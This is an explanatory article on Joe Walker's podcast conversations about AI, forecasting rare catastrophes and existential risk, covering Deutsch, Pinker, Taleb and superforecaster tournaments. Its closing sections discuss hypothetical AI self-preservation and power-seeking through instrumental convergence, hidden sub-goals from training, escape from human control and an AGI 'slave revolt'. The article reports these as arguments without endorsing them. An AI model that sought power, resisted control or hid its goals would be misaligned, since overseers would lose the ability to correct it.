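# Joe Walker's podcast conversations on AI, forecasting and existential risk

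## Who Joe Walker is and what he has said in his own name

Joe Walker is an Australian interviewer who hosts *The Joe Walker Podcast*, a long-form show whose guests include economists, scientists, philosophers, company founders and senior public servants. Two of his 2023 conversations lasted four and a half hours. Most episodes have little to do with AI, but since 2023 several guests have talked with him about machine intelligence, how far anyone can predict rare disasters, and whether humanity might destroy itself. Walker has given his own opinions on these subjects mainly in two end-of-year episodes in which a listener interviews him.

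Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though Walker's guests define it differently. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

### From hobby to full-time job

Walker has published the show since 14 May 2017, at first as *The Jolly Swagman Podcast*, named after the wandering labourer in the song "Waltzing Matilda". He started it with a friend, Gus, who later moved to New York for work and left it to him. On his website Walker calls the early podcast a hobby. At the time he was Operations Director at Forage, an education-technology company backed by the startup investor Y Combinator.

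Early in 2023 he won a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and in mid-September he left his day job. His website says "a couple of" these grants helped him go full-time. Walker (2023) was more guarded in *2023 Retrospective*, saying that the money covered some running costs but was not enough to live on, and that people apply mostly for the network and the "street cred". He also asked listeners for donations that year, but, as he had expected, they were not enough to sustain the show. In the second half of 2025, Bill Manos, a long-time listener, and his foundation gave support that Walker called very generous in *2025 Retrospective*. He prefers that arrangement to a partnership with a broadcaster or university because he does not want anyone editing his opinions.

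The change of name shows something of how Walker reasons. In August 2023 he asked his Twitter followers whether to drop "Jolly Swagman". Of the 431 people who answered, almost 70 per cent told him to keep it and 20 per cent to change it, but he changed it anyway. Walker argued that the voters were existing listeners who were attached to the name and would stay whatever he called the show. He wanted to know about Americans who had never heard of it, and the poll didn't reach them.

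### How he prepares

Walker attributes perhaps 80 per cent of good interviewing to preparation. His method explains how technical some of the conversations are and, he says, is part of the reason so few are about AI. The fullest description of it comes from October 2024, when Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs tools for learning, visited him in San Francisco while Walker was preparing to interview the economist Larry Summers. In *Behind the Scenes of My Interview Research Process*, released in January 2025, Walker took most of his examples from an interview he had just finished with Nassim Taleb, the former options trader who writes about rare events.

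Walker starts preparing for a guest on his wish list years ahead, keeping a running file of half-formed questions, links and criticisms. His files on Taleb were spread across several apps. One old entry was a question about what Taleb thought of the economist Eugene Fama's arguments about bubbles. Walker told Matuschak he would not ask it now because he thought it was badly phrased and it no longer interested him.

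When Walker needs to learn a whole field, he asks people who know it for a syllabus. To prepare for Taleb, he told a professor of statistics and friends in finance that he had two months to reach a decent undergraduate understanding of probability and statistics, and asked what he could leave out. Then he found a tutor with a physics background. On about eight Saturdays, they spent around five hours solving textbook problems at a university whiteboard. His aunt, a high-school maths teacher, reviewed the foundations with him. He also took Taleb's own two-week course, which ran for five hours a night over ten nights. All this comes to about 90 hours, and Walker does not count it as the intensive part.

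The intensive part of Walker's preparation lasts one to three weeks, at 8 to 14 hours a day. He had nine days for Taleb, which Matuschak estimated at another hundred hours. Walker reads a paper copy of the book and keeps a digital copy open in an AI tool, which he questions about passages he cannot follow. He marks anything worth remembering with a sticky tag. At the end of a chapter he removes the tags that later pages have made redundant and turns the rest (he guessed 70 per cent) into flashcards, which he reviews the next morning. For an earlier interview, with the cultural-evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, he wrote four or five hundred cards. He finds each day's reading easier when he remembers the previous day's.

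He starts his reading with a few questions he is excited about, and looks for reasons why they are confused or already answered. He thinks that if he asks a foolish question, the guest will lose respect for him and give worse answers. He finishes the list of questions the night before or a few hours before recording, and usually tells guests only the broad topics.

Walker came to the interview partly taught by the man he was about to question, which is an obvious risk. The probability textbooks were standard ones, but Taleb taught the course, gave Walker the technical book and told him which parts of his own work mattered most. Walker doesn't spend 200 hours preparing for every guest. For Katalin Karikó, the biochemist who later won a Nobel Prize for work behind the mRNA vaccines, he managed 10 to 20, much of it on the plane, and he was so embarrassed that he held back the recording for months.

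### Where AI and catastrophe sit among his subjects

The show's coverage of AI was patchy. Walker released a dozen episodes in 2023, and DJ Thornton, the economics PhD student who interviewed him for that year's retrospective, counted six in which AI came up, often as a single question. For example, Walker asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman whether AI systems would reduce bias, and asked the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey about the risks of China getting AGI. He approached the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram because he wanted to hear his thoughts on AI, but ran out of time to discuss them.

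In 2025 Walker turned to Australian government. *Eight Things I Learned From My Aussie Policy Series* (Walker, 2025) describes seven live events in Sydney and Melbourne, each with an expert guest. The series listing (Walker, 2025) includes one conversation that touches on AI, with the former Treasury secretary Ken Henry, which also covers tax, immigration and political courage. The feed of *The Joe Walker Podcast* lists similar topics at the end of the year: Peter Costello on tax reform, Hugh White on war between great powers, and Glyn Davis and Terry Moran on how cabinet works.

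The podcast then shifted towards AI. The podcast directory moon.fm (2026) lists no episodes between the retrospective of 31 December 2025 and mid-May 2026, and nine interviews from then to early November. Five are about AI, three are about immigration and one is about prime ministers. Four of the AI interviews belong to a series called "Compute in Australia", compute being the processing power needed to train and use AI systems.

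| Date | Guest | Where AI or catastrophe comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Richard Rhodes, historian of the atomic bomb | Nuclear weapons, with a parallel to AGI |
| 2023 | Stephen Wolfram, computer scientist | Limits on predicting what a computation will do |
| 2023 | Peter Singer, philosopher | The ethics of superintelligent beings |
| December 2023 | David Deutsch, physicist, and Steven Pinker, psychologist | AGI, P(doom) and dangerous technologies |
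| August 2024 (recorded) | Nassim Taleb | Probability and extreme events |
| Late 2024 | Larry Summers | AGI and the economy |
| 2 May 2025 | Ken Henry | AI as one policy issue among several |
| 25 November 2025 | Hugh White, strategist | Why great powers start disastrous wars |
| 3 June 2026 | Danielle Wood, chair of the Productivity Commission | AI and Australian economic policy |
| 16 August 2026 | Andrew Charlton, assistant minister | The government's AI and compute strategy |
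| 26 August 2026 | Janet Egan, security researcher | The strategic case for hosting compute |
| 13 October 2026 | Tim Nelson, energy economist | Powering 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres |
| 4 November 2026 | John Hempton, short seller | AI as a business |

The five 2026 episodes are overwhelmingly about money, electricity and national leverage, though Egan and Walker did discuss whether hosting data centres could give Australia some influence over AI safety. None has human extinction as its main subject. The 2023 and 2024 conversations are still the ones to consult on that.

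### What he believed in 2023

An interviewer's questions are weak evidence of what he thinks. Walker asked Singer whether humans should fade into history and wish their AI successors well, and Singer said yes. Walker was testing how far a utilitarian would go, and nothing suggests that Walker favours the idea himself. In the retrospectives, where he is the guest, it is easier to tell which views he holds and which he is only trying out.

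Walker called AI a "blind spot" in his year when he spoke to Thornton, in an episode that Chartable (2023), another podcast directory, dates to 29 December. He had covered AI little relative to its importance, partly on purpose as a hedge against the hype, and he still felt he had not been rigorous about it. The dialogue between Deutsch and Pinker bothered him most. His software kept freezing, so at times he could neither follow the discussion nor interrupt it, and he never got to make two arguments he had wanted to raise.

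He took the first from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it instrumental convergence. It distinguishes an agent's terminal goal, what it ultimately wants, from its instrumental goals, which help it get there. Agents with quite different terminal goals are likely to share many instrumental ones, such as continuing to exist, acquiring resources and developing technology. An AI could come into conflict with people over these goals without hating anyone. Walker added that training might give a model sub-goals its makers cannot see. He called this a core issue missing from the discussion, and said he had meant to raise it with Pinker.

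He defended the second argument more directly. He understood Deutsch to be saying that the friends of progress must rely on good ideas and speed to stay ahead of its enemies. Walker replied that attack beats defence, because some technologies do damage that nobody can block or easily undo, and it takes only one malicious or incompetent person to use them. His extreme example was a civilisation that makes black holes and fires them at its neighbours, who cannot build a wall against them. If such technologies exist, being ahead on average does not protect you. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not establish how many technologies are like this or whether AI is one of them. When Thornton asked what followed for AGI policy, Walker said he supposed the point applied and that he did not have "very formed thoughts on this yet".

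Thornton also asked whether humans are just Turing machines, meaning whether a computer could in principle do everything a brain does. Walker's default was yes because he leans towards materialism, though he was open to there being something special about biology. If the answer is yes, there is no barrier in principle to AGI.

He was firmer about nuclear weapons. He had grown up without fearing them, but after preparing for Rhodes he definitely regarded them as a real risk, one that could change what counts as a good career. In his research, he was struck by the American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed about 100,000 people in one night. Because conventional bombing could already do that, he said he did not know how much nuclear weapons added to deterrence, or whether they explain the absence of great-power war since 1945.

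Walker is instinctively sceptical of forecasting. He interviewed Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical patterns in history that might help anticipate political breakdown, and objected that technological change is too random for such a project. The standard objection comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, so nobody can predict a history that depends on it. Walker thought this dismissed Turchin too quickly, because Popper himself allowed conditional predictions, such as economists' predictions of what will follow from a shortage. Even so, Walker still thought his own criticisms were right.

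### What he believed at the end of 2025

Two years later Zac Gross, a macroeconomist at Monash University, pointed out that nearly every podcast except Walker's had turned to AI. Walker agreed that he had undertreated it and gave several reasons. He picks topics where he can add something others would not, and by December 2025 everybody was covering AI. He would also want three or four weeks to prepare before interviewing the head of an AI lab, which he found daunting. And he had come to doubt that scaling up large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would produce AGI. He offered this opinion as "a complete rank amateur" and told listeners to take it with a grain of salt.

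Only the third reason is about AI itself. The first would hold even if he thought AGI were a year away. His memory of 2023 had also shifted a little. He now recalled AI as so underrated then that he felt like screaming about it from the rooftops, but in 2023 he had said he was holding back to offset the hype.

Later Gross asked him to rate various ideas as overrated or underrated, including the idea that AGI would appear in the next couple of years and transform the world. Walker said the probability of that was overrated, and that he would be "very surprised" to see AGI by the end of the decade. If it did come, he did not expect utopia overnight. One reason was Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for services that machines cannot speed up to take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The other was that, judging by economic history, societies are slow to adopt a technology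 after it is invented. He granted that AI might help to spread itself, and that ChatGPT had been among the fastest-growing consumer products on the internet, but he still expected slower diffusion than the enthusiasts did. He nonetheless called AI "a massive deal" as a technological revolution.

Walker comes closest to giving a timeline with the phrase "very surprised", but he attaches no percentage to it, and he gives no P(doom) in either retrospective. His doubts about timing are also little evidence of how dangerous he thinks AGI would be, since a person can think it both distant and dangerous. In the same game he called the likelihood of a conflict between the United States and China underrated, meaning that public intellectuals should worry about it much more. He said nuclear weapons for democracies such as Australia and Japan were "becoming less overrated", because he found America's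 promise to protect its allies less and less credible.

Walker discussed his change of mind about housing at greater length than any other. He and Gross had met in 2019 arguing on Twitter over whether Australian house prices were a bubble, and in 2025 Walker conceded that his forecast had been wrong. He gave much of the credit to the economist Peter Tulip, whose episode also led to what Walker called his biggest intellectual update of the year. He had asked Tulip how long new supply would take to lower prices in Sydney and Melbourne by 30 to 40 per cent under the most ambitious deregulation imaginable. By Tulip's rule of thumb, each extra 1 per cent of housing lowers prices by about 2.5 per cent, so a fall of that size would require 12 to 16 per cent more homes, which Tulip estimated would take 10 to 20 years. Walker still favours building more homes but no longer believes this can solve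 the problem within a few terms of government. On AI, he reported growing scepticism but no comparable reversal.

### The turn to compute in 2026

By August 2026, when he announced his new series in *Compute in Australia*, Walker was writing that AI would be at least as big as the internet and "maybe as big as the Industrial Revolution". He was increasingly anxious about whether Australians would keep access to the best models, and thought the compute question might be the most important one facing the country.

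He argues that AI agents will soon handle so much of commerce, health care and government that losing them would be like losing water or the internet. Australia is unlikely to build leading models itself. He cites an estimate that doing so would cost a coalition of middle powers 500 billion US dollars over four years, about twelve times Australia's annual defence budget. Australia will therefore import them, mostly from American companies subject to American law. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls denying foreigners access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in practice the company had to suspend them for everyone. He thinks Australia can offer space and power for data centres. It could speed up approvals and grid connections in return for access to models on the same terms as the American market. The agreement could also give Australia the right to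 cut the power or take over the chips if that access ended.

This idea is called "compute-for-access". Walker says the series is not meant to advocate it specifically, and he presents it as one example of what compute might be traded for. He recognises its main weakness, that a contract with a company does not bind the White House. At most, it gives companies that have invested billions in Australia a reason to lobby for Australians in Washington. The case also depends on an assumption he states, that the leading models will stay well ahead of the open ones anyone can download.

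Walker has a modest stake in the subject. He told newsletter readers that he had co-written an essay on Australia's data-centre opportunity with two people from e61, an economic research institute that sponsors the podcast. He disclosed in *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* that Charlton, the first guest in the series, co-founded e61 before entering Parliament and is no longer involved with it. Around September he also linked in the newsletter to two pieces on risk, one by Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the independent investigators of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and one arguing that AI can help plan a bioweapon but that building one is still hard. He recommended both without comment, so the links show only what he was reading.

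The announcement does not mention AGI, and it is consistent with expecting no AGI before 2030. Its view of how fast AI will spread is harder to reconcile with what he told Gross in December 2025, when he expected people and institutions to slow society's absorption of AI. Eight months later he wrote that AI would be a utility "pretty soon". He has not said that he changed his mind, and "pretty soon" does not commit him to a date, but he now seems to expect AI to spread a good deal faster than he did.

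## Whether rare catastrophes can be given probabilities

Nobody can work out the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none. Some researchers state a probability anyway, and several of Walker's guests think they shouldn't. Walker came to the question through economics. In 2020 he interviewed Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, about "radical uncertainty", which King thinks can't be expressed as a probability. King's co-author, John Kay, also came on the show. In December 2020 Walker asked the Harvard economist Ed Glaeser what a good Bayesian would have made of the American housing market in the 2000s.

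Bayesianism is the view that rational beliefs come in degrees that obey the rules of probability, and that people should update them in light of evidence. A Bayesian can give a probability to an event that has never happened, because the probability is a measure of her confidence and doesn't have to be based on how often such events have happened.

### Deutsch's case against Bayesianism

In *Against Bayesianism*, Walker told the physicist David Deutsch that he wanted to find out which predictions people can legitimately make. The podcast directory Podm8 dates the episode to 24 April 2022.

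Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but he rejects the idea that science works by raising and lowering the probabilities of theories. He starts from Karl Popper's claim that observations never justify a theory. However many sunrises we have seen, it is logically possible that the sun will not rise tomorrow, and Deutsch thinks the inference still fails if we conclude only that it will probably rise. On this account, scientists guess, criticise the guesses and keep whatever survives. A surviving theory has withstood criticism that its rivals did not, but it has no probability.

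He adds a mathematical argument that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight. The hypothesis is that it landed on six, and the evidence is that the number is even. The evidence raises the probability of six from 1/6 to 1/3. But "six" is equivalent to saying that the number is even and that it is either six or odd. The evidence establishes the first claim. The second is the part that goes beyond the evidence, and its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In general, for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*, the probability of this second part falls by (1 − P(*h* given *e*)) × (1 − P(*e*)). That amount is never negative, so evidence never raises the probability of the part of a theory that goes beyond it.

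Bayesians usually accept the arithmetic but dispute what it means. "Six or odd" is a strange way to represent what the hypothesis adds, and it naturally becomes less likely once the odd numbers are ruled out. A bet on six is still twice as likely to win as before. That reply seems good enough for deciding what to do.

Deutsch's argument about the future is harder to answer. It starts from Popper's point that you can't foresee a discovery without already having made it. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power. Even if he had known about it, he might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have foreseen the environmental movement that opposed it.

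Deutsch therefore separates prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars unless someone moves it, and they can explain why moving it would take extreme changes in human affairs. A prophecy is a claim about the future without such an explanation. He applies the same distinction to probabilities. Astronomers understand the asteroid belt well enough to calculate the chance that something from it will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. He thinks there is no way to estimate the chance of a hit by an object from the Oort cloud, far beyond the planets. Deutsch answered "Basically, absolutely not" when Walker asked whether figures like the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six for an existential catastrophe within a century should help set priorities.

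Walker was a sympathetic interviewer, and cited the economist Ken Binmore in support of Deutsch's view. Binmore builds on Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, who held that it makes sense only in "small worlds", where you can consider every possibility before acting. High finance and the macroeconomy are large worlds. But Walker also pointed out that Deutsch had written in his own book that humans would achieve immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had put it like that, it was a prophecy and he was wrong. He would defend only the claim that no known law limits the human lifespan.

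Walker collects old books about the future, mainly to remind himself not to prophesy, and he asked Deutsch for his favourite failed predictions. Deutsch instead named a success, a book he remembered from the 1970s that predicted the Soviet Union would collapse around 1984. He admired it because it explained why the system could not last, and said it was only five years out, though the state was dissolved in 1991, about seven years after the predicted date. The example is awkward for Deutsch because the collapse depended on what millions of people would come to believe and want, which is the sort of thing he says nobody can foresee. If a good enough explanation permits that prediction, the difference between prediction and prophecy looks like one of degree.

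Walker then raised Nick Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball destroys civilisation. Deutsch objected to the probability calculation the metaphor implies. He said every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge protects people against dangers they don't yet know about. He also noted that no civilisation has ever died from too much scientific knowledge, whereas many could have been saved by a little more. Almost all of that record predates weapons that could destroy a civilisation, so it provides little evidence about them. Discoveries can also make drawing a black ball more likely, since the physics that led to reactors also led to bombs.

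### Why state a number at all

The standard Bayesian defence is that nobody can avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that divides its money between pandemics and asteroids acts as if it had a view of how likely each is. If the odds implied by someone's choices break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer her bets that she finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens.

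Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more practical version in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says that people who debate policy on AI or biological risks already assume that the risks are large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Writing the numbers down lets people see where they disagree, even if the numbers may all be wrong.

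Deutsch thinks people should act on the best explanation available and build up general knowledge. That works well when one theory is clearly better than its rivals. It helps less when the best explanation shows that something can happen but not how often. Deutsch wants the knowledge to build nuclear-powered spaceships in case an asteroid comes from a direction nobody is watching, and he thinks people do too little about artificial pandemics, but someone has to decide how much to spend on each.

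The betting argument shows only that a person's odds should be consistent, and consistent odds can still be badly wrong.

### Fat tails and misleading averages

Nassim Taleb uses probabilities all the time but objects to what people do with them. Walker interviewed him in 2024 in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, and introduced him as perhaps the thinker who had influenced Walker most. Walker first asked how you can tell that a field is prone to extreme events if it hasn't had one yet.

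Human height has thin tails because biology limits how tall anyone can grow, so no single person can shift the average of a large crowd by much. A distribution has fat tails when rare extreme events account for much of the total effect, as they do with prices, pandemics and wars. Taleb calls this domain "Extremistan". He advised Walker to assume fat tails unless you know something about the underlying process that rules them out. Someone who assumes thin tails can get a terrible surprise, whereas someone who assumes fat tails expects both long quiet periods and sudden disasters. This is a sensible rule of caution, but as a theory it has the weakness Popper warned about, since no quiet period could count against it.

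Fat tails also mean that there is no typical extreme event. In a normal distribution, values more than three standard deviations above the mean average only about 3.3 standard deviations above it. In Taleb's illustration, by contrast, companies with sales above $10 million average $15 million, and those above $2 billion average $3 billion. In the simplest fat-tailed distribution, the Pareto, the average above any threshold is the threshold multiplied by α/(α − 1). The tail exponent, α, measures how quickly large events become rare, and Taleb's company figures imply an α of 3. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Taleb puts α for pandemic deaths at about one half. The size of the human population limits the death toll, so the true average is finite, but it still depends overwhelmingly on disasters larger than any in most records.

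An average of past data will therefore usually be too low. Taleb calls the average of the process that generates the data the "shadow mean", and estimates that for deaths in war it is about three times the historical figure. He and Pasquale Cirillo also found that wars killing more than ten million people come a little over a century apart on average, and that the time since the last one does not help predict when the next will come. If the true rate were one a century, 80 years without such a war would happen by luck about 45 per cent of the time. Taleb uses this to argue against Steven Pinker's claim that violence has declined. He told Walker that about 300 years without such a war would show that the distribution had changed. At a rate of one a century, a gap that long would happen by luck about 5 per cent of the time. He accepts that the world may already have changed, but says that the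 statistics cannot show it.

These are probabilities for catastrophes, and Taleb is happy to give them. He objects to separating a probability from the size of the outcome. This is his quarrel with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Walker asked whether the quarrel came down to the difference between yes-or-no questions and outcomes that vary in size, and it mostly does. The answer to "Will there be a war?" is the same whether the war kills two people or 600,000. Similarly, a trader may think the market has a 70 per cent chance of rising 1 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of falling 10 per cent. He should bet against it even though he expects it to rise, because holding shares would lose him 2.3 per cent on average.

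Small errors in a forecast's assumptions can also produce large errors in its results. If an epidemic grows continuously at 25 per cent a day and a forecaster assumes 20 per cent, her estimate of its size after 60 days will be too low by a factor of about 20.

Walker suggested that yes-or-no forecasts must have some value, and Taleb conceded little beyond elections. Walker also raised the example of Winston Churchill, who was wrong about the gold standard, India and Gallipoli but right about Hitler. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, weights every question equally, so Churchill's would have been terrible. Taleb said that even if superforecasters turned out to have done well over decades, he would change his mind only if they made money from something other than being paid to forecast.

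His objection is strong for wars and pandemics. It is weaker for extinction, which really is a yes-or-no event and comes in one size.

### A good bet that ruins the player

Taleb's other reason for distrusting averages is ergodicity, the subject of an August 2021 episode of The Jolly Swagman Podcast with the physicist Ole Peters. In *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems*, Griebsch (2021) quotes Peters's definition that a quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes.

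The standard example is a coin game in which you stake everything you have on each toss. Heads adds 50 per cent to your money and tails takes away 40 per cent. The expected result of a toss is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent per toss. Suppose many people start with $100 and each play 100 tosses. The expected final sum is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead. About 14 per cent of players do, and a very few of them hold nearly all the money.

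Taleb described a Twitter fight with the behavioural economist Richard Thaler over whether a rational person could refuse a bet with a 55 per cent chance of winning. Taleb thinks a rational person could, because people who take such bets take them repeatedly. He compares judging a single bet to judging smoking by the risk of one cigarette. Peters goes further and argues that economists have misunderstood choice under uncertainty. The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, called these "rather strong assertions". Economists can also justify refusing the coin game by assuming that each extra dollar matters less the richer you are. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a player should refuse it.

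Like a single player of the coin game, humanity gets one run through history and cannot average its luck with that of other worlds. A 1 per cent chance of extinction each year leaves only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. The coin game doesn't support refusing all risk, though, because a player who stakes a quarter of her money each time grows richer by about 0.6 per cent a round.

### When precaution should override cost-benefit analysis

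The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should not do something that might cause grave harm until they have good reason to think it safe. Walker discussed it with the economist Russ Roberts in July 2020, during the pandemic. Taleb defends a narrower version, which he calls "non-naive", for harm that could spread through a whole system, could not be undone, and cannot be estimated well. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average harm with the average gain, but under these conditions the average harm cannot be known and no gain makes up for ruin.

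By this test Taleb opposes releasing genetically modified organisms into nature but accepts nuclear power, because a small reactor exploding in California would not affect Bogotá. He cites Mao's campaign against sparrows as a warning. The birds ate insects, so killing them let the insects multiply, and he blames the campaign for the Great Famine. He would restrict the use of a dangerous technology but not research.

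Walker put the main practical objection to Taleb, which is that a clever person can tell a story in which almost anything leads to a spreading, irreversible disaster, and governments can't prepare for everything. Taleb answered that he believed in survival, and that his version of the precautionary principle was meant to identify what does *not* need precaution. This helps, but it doesn't answer the deeper objection that holding back can be ruinous too. A ban on a modified crop might one day worsen a famine, and Deutsch thinks that slowing the growth of knowledge is what destroys civilisations. If any conceivable route to ruin is enough for a veto, the principle forbids both the technology and the ban. Choosing between them requires judging which story is more plausible. Taleb does this by looking at how harm would spread, which is close to Deutsch's demand for explanations.

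Walker tested the principle on AI that could improve itself by automating AI research. Taleb doubted that it was a threat. He said that a robot cannot climb stairs, though some already could, and that people can switch computers off. Walker replied that most people who worry about AI don't see robotics as the obstacle, since a system that kept making itself smarter would find such problems easier. "Let's see if it can do that," Taleb said, adding that the time for constraints would be when it could.

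He took the opposite approach to Covid. In January 2020 he and the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam wrote a memo urging early action, because a process that multiplies is easiest to stop at the start. Self-improving AI, if possible, would also multiply. His rule of leaving research alone fits this case badly, because in Walker's scenario the research itself is dangerous.

### What the forecasters' record shows

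Tetlock's tournaments showed that carefully selected ordinary people could match or beat experts on some political questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. More than a hundred superforecasters and specialists estimated the probability of a catastrophe by several dates up to 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

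| Outcome by 2100, from any cause | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Superforecasters and specialists differ by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, so both sets of figures could be far off. Superforecasters may know too little about the subject, and specialists may be biased towards thinking it dangerous. Scoring the extinction forecasts can't settle which group is right, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

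A follow-up study of 22 people looked for the source of the disagreement about AI. One group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the other put it at 0.1 per cent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their estimates. They also considered questions that events would answer by 2030 and, on average, expected the most useful of these to close about one percentage point of the gap. Karger thinks the groups differ in their long-run expectations and in how fragile they take the world to be. Their estimates were much closer over a thousand years, with the worried group seeing a 40 per cent chance of a broader set of AI disasters and the sceptics 30 per cent.

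Forecasts are easier to judge when the questions resolve within months. The forecasting site Metaculus can give professional forecasters and bots the same questions and score both once the answers are known. Forecasters get steady feedback on such questions, which they don't get on extinction.

Forecasts of AI's progress fall somewhere between the two, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did badly at them. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests, as did the specialists, though by less. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, years before either group expected.

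These results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 1 per cent estimate, to the extent that it assumed AI would arrive slowly. They don't show that the specialists' 6 per cent estimate is right, because someone can misjudge how fast a technology will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

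## How seriously to take the risk of human extinction

Any estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone depends on what an advanced system would be like and what goals it would have. In his December 2023 episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker questioned two men who disagree about both, though neither expects AI to cause human extinction. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks AGI is an incoherent idea. Deutsch saw no sign of AGI yet, but he is sure that someone will build it one day and that it will be a person.

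### Pinker: intelligence as a set of tools

Pinker starts from the claim that intelligence is a mechanism for solving particular problems in particular environments. He thinks people are wrong to treat it as a substance that Einstein had more of than the average person, and that engineers could refine until a computer has more than Einstein. He also sees little reason to want one machine that does everything, because specialised ones are more efficient. In his view, nobody needs a device that can both fly across the Atlantic and do brain surgery, and he thought it was a mistake to hope that ChatGPT would eventually drive a car.

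He then argues that intelligence is not much use without knowledge, which takes time to acquire. Even a brilliant machine has to wait for a clinical trial to learn whether a drug works, so it can't suddenly know everything and escape human control. Finally, he follows the philosopher David Hume in separating a system's goals from its intelligence. A very capable system would not want freedom or power unless somebody gave it that goal. He concludes that engineers should build AI systems as tools rather than agents, and should treat safety as part of making a tool work, just as not blowing out is part of being a good bicycle tyre.

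Pinker's argument for specialisation has held up poorly. By late 2026, general-purpose models could write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks on their own. Pinker had granted that a single machine could in theory converse, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. He doubted that it made sense to build anything so broad, but companies have made substantial progress towards building such a machine.

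His point about knowledge is better, though it applies more to medicine than to computing. Deutsch agreed with it, saying that an AI would need slow experiments to improve its own hardware. Improving software can be much quicker because the experiments run on computers, and mathematics needs no laboratory. An AI might also be dangerous without knowing everything, if it learned faster than the people trying to control it.

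### Deutsch: an AGI as a person

Deutsch derives the possibility of AGI from the theory of computation:

1. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. Ordinary computers come close to it.
2. Such a machine can reproduce any computation that a physical object performs.
3. The brain is a physical object and thinking is a computation, so some program would think as people do.
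4. No program can exceed the abilities of a universal machine, so an AGI is the most that any AI could be.
5. Nothing happens in a brain except computation, so a program that thinks as people do would also have feelings, and would deserve rights.

On this view, we lack only the knowledge of how to write an AGI program. Deutsch thinks that forcing AGIs to do huge computations for us would be slavery, and that a slave revolt is the most plausible route to doom. He would prevent one by educating AGIs and letting them join society as people. He guesses that we will have the sense to do this.

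Pinker doubted that the program would feel anything. Deutsch offered a thought experiment in which someone replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and the person never notices. Pinker replied that an outside observer would notice nothing, but for the person it might be like falling asleep and never waking, while the body went on talking. He doesn't think anyone can settle the question.

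They also disagreed about obedience. Deutsch said that a creative system can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will require. Returning to his example of energy in 1900, he said that a machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that an inventive machine would need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, which takes values, and that a system that could not revise its values would eventually get stuck.

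Pinker's argument is stronger here. An engineer can switch from steam to solar power and still want electricity, so revising some values doesn't mean rejecting the task. Models that find new proofs on request also look creative and fairly obedient. Deutsch could deny that they are creative, as he did with ChatGPT, pointing out that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. But if he counts nothing as creative until it can refuse orders, his claim becomes true by definition.

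### The case for worrying

Nick Bostrom's argument that AI is dangerous starts from a premise he shares with Pinker, that goals are separate from intelligence. Intelligence doesn't by itself make a system care about people, just as it doesn't make it want power. Bostrom's next step is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power, even if nobody programmed it to. Walker regretted not raising this argument with Pinker. Pinker would answer that a useful AI has several goals, including avoiding harm to people. That answer works if engineers can reliably give a system the goals they intend. But they train current models on examples and rewards instead of writing the goals in directly, and they can't simply inspect a model to see what it has learned.

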